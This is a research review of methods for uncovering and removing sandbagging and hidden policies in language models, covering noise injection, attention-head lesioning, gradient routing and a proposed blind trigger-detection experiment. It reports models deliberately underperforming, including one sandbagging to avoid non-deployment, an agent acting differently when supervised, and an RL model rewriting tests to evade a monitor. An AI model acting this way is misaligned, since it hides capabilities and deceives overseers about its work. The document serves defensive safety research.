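A sandbagging model's policy is active during the test, so an investigator can try to disrupt it without knowing where in the network it is. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) did this in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* by adding Gaussian noise to a model's weights. Noise normally makes a model perform worse, but in a sandbagging model it may interfere with the underperformance before it does much harm to the underlying ability.

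Suppose a model could score 80% but has a policy that keeps its score at 30%. If noise lowers the score it could reach to 70% and disables the policy on half the questions, the model scores about 70% on that half and about 30% on the rest, so its overall score rises to about 50%. If the noise damages the ability first, the score only falls. The test therefore depends on the policy being more fragile than the ability it conceals.

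The researchers increased the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, using five series of random draws. They then computed an improvement ratio, which is the best score with noise divided by the score without it. Some of their results, in which "locked" means password-locked:

| Model | Test | Ratio when honest | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, prompted | School science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
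| Llama-3-8B, prompted | Hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral-7B, prompted | School mathematics | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, locked | School mathematics | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, given an incentive | School mathematics | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The ratio was higher for the sandbagging version in every pair tested. A simple classifier based on the ratio alone was 96.2% accurate on models left out of its training. The Mistral Large case is closest to spontaneous sandbagging, because the model was told to do its best but underperformed after reading a developer's note that it would not be deployed if it did too well. Two of the noisy versions scored 100% on 30 problems where the model had scored 66.6%, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note.

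A high ratio does not always mean that a hidden ability has returned. Phi-3-medium must have started at about 10% or less on the science questions, since no score can exceed 100%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so noise that made its answers random would produce a ratio of at least 2.5. The mathematics problems don't have this weakness, because they require a written answer. The ratio also uses the best of about 500 scores, so chance alone raises it somewhat above 1 even for a model with no hidden ability.

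The method gave weaker results after the auditing exercise, when Taylor and colleagues tried it on Cedar and Oak, two models they had fine-tuned from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.018), but the standard deviations were 0.116 and 0.076, so the two distributions overlapped heavily. Scores also sometimes rose when the password was present. The researchers had typically seen ratios of about 2 in models that were only prompted to sandbag.

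In November 2026, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, used noise as one of several comparison methods. On a broad multiple-choice exam, it changed the scores of four prompted models as follows:

| Model | Change from noise, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +29.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +24.2 |
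| Mistral-24B | +8.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.4 |

The result for Llama varied widely between trials, with a standard deviation of 19 points. Two password-locked versions of Mistral reached an accuracy of only about 16% with noise, but 57% and 50% when the start of their answer was written for them. Two other versions, trained to resist attempts to restore their abilities, scored almost exactly zero with noise.

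These failures are consistent with the idea that noise exposes only fragile policies. Noise can easily stop a model from following an instruction in the prompt, but a policy trained into the weights may be as robust as any other skill. The two password-locked models in the 2024 study are an exception, so how the lock was trained probably matters too.

Training on correct answers removed the lock more reliably. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned Cedar and Oak on a single correct demonstration of a test, and both recovered their full performance on it. The same method also raised an honest model's score on one test by 10 percentage points, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Neither noise nor retraining identifies the units responsible, and neither would expose a policy that stays dormant throughout the test, because the model's score would not be suppressed.

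### Silencing heads chosen by their connections

Niyigaba and colleagues' own method is closer to clustering and lesioning. They treated each attention head as a node in a network and looked for heads whose connections change when a model sandbags:

1. Ask the model 400 questions under an honest prompt and under a prompt that encourages wrong answers. Record the output of every head at the last token before the answer.
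2. Measure how strongly the outputs of each pair of heads vary together across questions, and link the top 25% of pairs.
3. Use the honest condition to divide the heads into communities of similar heads.
4. For each head, compute the share of all other heads that are both in its community and linked to it. Subtract the honest value from the sandbagging value.
5. Silence the heads with the largest losses, taking a proportional number from each community.

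The strength of a link is −½ Σ log(1 − ρ²), where each ρ is a correlation between matched patterns in the two heads' outputs. A correlation of 0.5 contributes 0.14 and one of 0.9 contributes 0.83, so strong correlations count for much more than weak ones.

Sandbagging weakened the links within communities by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points for all four models and all four ways of finding communities. Rewording the honest prompt changed the same measure by at most 0.24 points, so sandbagging had a larger effect than rewording, though sometimes only slightly.

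Silencing the selected heads raised the sandbagging models' accuracy by more than the average for 20 random sets, including sets matched by layer or by number of links. It lowered accuracy under the honest prompt by at most 1.25 points. These controls are better than those in most lesion studies, but exceeding the average of the random sets is a weaker result than exceeding nearly all of them.

The lesions added little on password-locked models. Combined with writing the start of the answer, they raised accuracy from 57.03% to 57.57% in one model and left it at 50.27% in another. A version that trains a small correction for each selected head did much better than noise, reaching 52% in both models, but it needs correct demonstrations.

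In the prompted experiments, the researchers also knew which prompt asked for honest answers and which encouraged wrong ones. An investigator who could get honest answers for comparison would already have a way to see what the model can do. Niyigaba and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish a causal link between the change in connections and the tendency to sandbag.

### Training a behaviour into known units

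A developer who controls training can avoid the search by deciding in advance where a behaviour should go. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to do this. Normally, every training example can change every weight. With gradient routing, the update for weight *k* on example *z* is roughly

Δθ(*k*) = −η × *m*(*k*, *z*) × ∂*L*(*z*)/∂θ(*k*)

where *L* is the loss, η the learning rate and *m* a mask that the developer chooses. If *m* is 1 for the designated weights and 0 for the others, the example can teach only the designated part. (The original version usually applies the mask to units' activities during the backward pass instead of to the weights themselves.) After training, the developer deletes the designated units.

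In one experiment, an agent learned a small-scale concealed policy, behaving differently when watched. The agent moves around a grid of 25 squares and should reach a diamond but avoid a ghost. The supervisor can tell which one it reached only in some episodes, and the agent can see whether a square is supervised. Ordinary training penalized the agent for reaching a ghost whenever the supervisor could see it. The agent learned to avoid supervised ghosts and go to nearby unsupervised ones.

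Cloud and colleagues trained another agent with two modules. Supervised diamond episodes updated one module, supervised ghost episodes updated the other, and unsupervised episodes updated the whole network. After training, they kept only the diamond module in use, and the agent went to diamonds even without supervision. With 5% of squares supervised, it performed about as well as the other methods did with six times as much supervision.

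Most of the training episodes had no label, so the method would fail if the rest of the network learned the unwanted behaviour from unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues propose that a process they call absorption prevents this. Once the designated units can handle the labelled examples, they also help with similar unlabelled ones. This leaves little error for other units to correct, so those units learn less of the behaviour.

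Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested how well this works when labels are wrong. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, and reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward units in each layer for Spanish. Labelled Spanish stories could update only the reserved parts. They switched off the reserved parts for some of the English stories so that the rest of the model would learn to work without them. They trained the model normally on all other stories.

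When some Spanish stories were unlabelled, deleting the reserved parts removed Spanish more thoroughly than leaving out the labelled Spanish stories did, but the model's English was somewhat worse. Less Spanish leaked into the other parts as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, although all of these models are tiny by current standards. In a larger test, with 254 million parameters and English Wikipedia, the method removed knowledge of biology but needed about 6% more computation for the same general performance.

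Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the idea to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend. An 8-billion-parameter model had to combine given numbers into an expression equal to a target value. It returned one program with its solution and another that tested the solution. It received the full reward if the solution passed, so it could cheat by rewriting the test. A monitor caught tests that accepted any solution but missed the other forms of cheating.

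When training penalized the cheating that the monitor caught, the model learned to cheat in another way. It stopped writing trivial tests but removed a rule from the test on about 26% of problems, so a developer who relied on the monitor would have thought it honest. Ward and colleagues instead added two sets of new units to the model, one of which could later be deleted. Attempts that the monitor flagged updated only the removable set, and all other attempts updated both. The monitor never affected the reward, so the model gained no reward by evading it. With both sets in place, the model wrote trivial tests on up to 38% of problems. Deleting the removable set reduced all cheating to nearly zero, and the model still solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. Without this routing of updates, a model with the same two sets cheated on about 22% of problems after the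 deletion.

In this experiment, cheating that the monitor would have missed never became common, so the results don't show that deleting the units can remove it. The evidence for that comes from six toy environments with a much smaller model. In one, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and earned extra reward for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor missed only "indeed", and penalizing the answers it flagged led the model to use that word all the time. In these environments, routing followed by deletion reduced both detectable and undetectable cheating. But part of the training with routing also penalized flagged answers, so the reduction can't be credited to routing alone.

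The method has failed in other ways. If nearly every attempt involves cheating, the model has no honest behaviour to learn from. Removing the units can also remove useful skills that the model has stored in them. In two toy environments, performance fell almost to zero without additional training to make the rest of the model work without those units. Removal also fails if what the model learns from flagged cheating does not carry over to unflagged cheating.

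The evidence for absorption is also mixed. Shilov and colleagues found that training on unlabelled Spanish stories mainly updated the parts of the model reserved for Spanish. Ward and colleagues saw no such clear separation in exploratory tests. They suggest that a model that already cheats in one way may gain less from discovering others.

Gradient routing doesn't reveal a policy in a finished network. It also needs some examples of the unwanted behaviour, and a schemer that behaved well throughout training would supply none. Where such examples exist, however, the developer knows which units to silence before running any test, unlike in a search through ordinary clusters. Cloud and colleagues also suggest watching when a designated module becomes strongly active, which might show that the network is about to use the behaviour even on an input no tester would have thought to try.

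### A blind experiment

In most of the studies of hidden behaviours, researchers already had the trigger or a description of the behaviour. Taylor and colleagues' auditing exercise is a better example of how to test whether a method can find a policy without this help. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The other three had harmless oddities, such as double negatives, meant to mislead a second team that had to identify the sandbaggers. After 160 hours of work without training the models, the second team had classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train them, it classified two correctly, still fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin flips.

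Five models are too few to measure how well a method works. Small recurrent networks take little enough compute to train that an experiment could use many more, and the 20 tasks are already well understood.

One team trains 40 networks, half with Softplus units and half with Tanh. For each network, the team tosses a coin to decide whether to plant a hidden task. The trigger is a pair of successive stimuli in Dly DM 1, the first within a chosen 10-degree window and the second within the opposite window. Since the second stimulus always lies 90 to 270 degrees from the first, this pair occurs on about one trial in 650. The networks without a hidden task receive the same number of extra trials with these stimuli, but with the correct responses. Otherwise the analysts might detect the unusual training instead of the policy.

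In half of the planted networks, the trigger makes the network respond opposite to the correct direction, which it can do with parts it uses in the Anti tasks. In the rest, the trigger shifts the response by an angle that depends on the length of the delay, a computation that none of the 20 tasks requires. If a computation that no other task uses gets its own units, the second hidden policy should be easier to find and remove, particularly in Softplus networks.

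In the blind search, the analysts receive the weights and may run 100 ordinary trials per task, but they don't know the trigger or either hidden behaviour. Without the limit on trials, anybody could find a trigger in such a small network by trying every pair of directions. A sample of 100 trials has about an 86% chance of containing no trigger. The analysts may cluster and lesion the units, and they may also switch on units that stay silent in every ordinary trial to see whether this produces a strange response. They then say which networks have a hidden task and name up to 20 suspect units in each. A second group sees the same trials without access to the units and also says which networks have a hidden task. Comparing the two groups shows how much access to the units helps.

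The informed search begins after the analysts have submitted their answers, when the referee reveals the trigger. The analysts choose units again using one set of triggered trials, and the referee measures the effect of silencing those units on a separate set. A successful lesion restores the correct response on triggered trials and leaves performance on all 20 ordinary tasks intact. The referee compares the analysts' lesion with lesions of random groups of units from the same network, of the same size and similar activity.

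Random guessing would classify 27 or more of the 40 networks correctly only about 2% of the time, so a score that high would be reasonable evidence that the method works. If the analysts failed at first but found effective units once they knew the trigger, the policy would have separable units and the first failure would be due to sampling. If they failed both times, they would next use the known trigger to look for rotated subspaces. If that also failed, the policy might share too much with the ordinary tasks for any selective lesion to remove it, or the search might have missed the right subspace.
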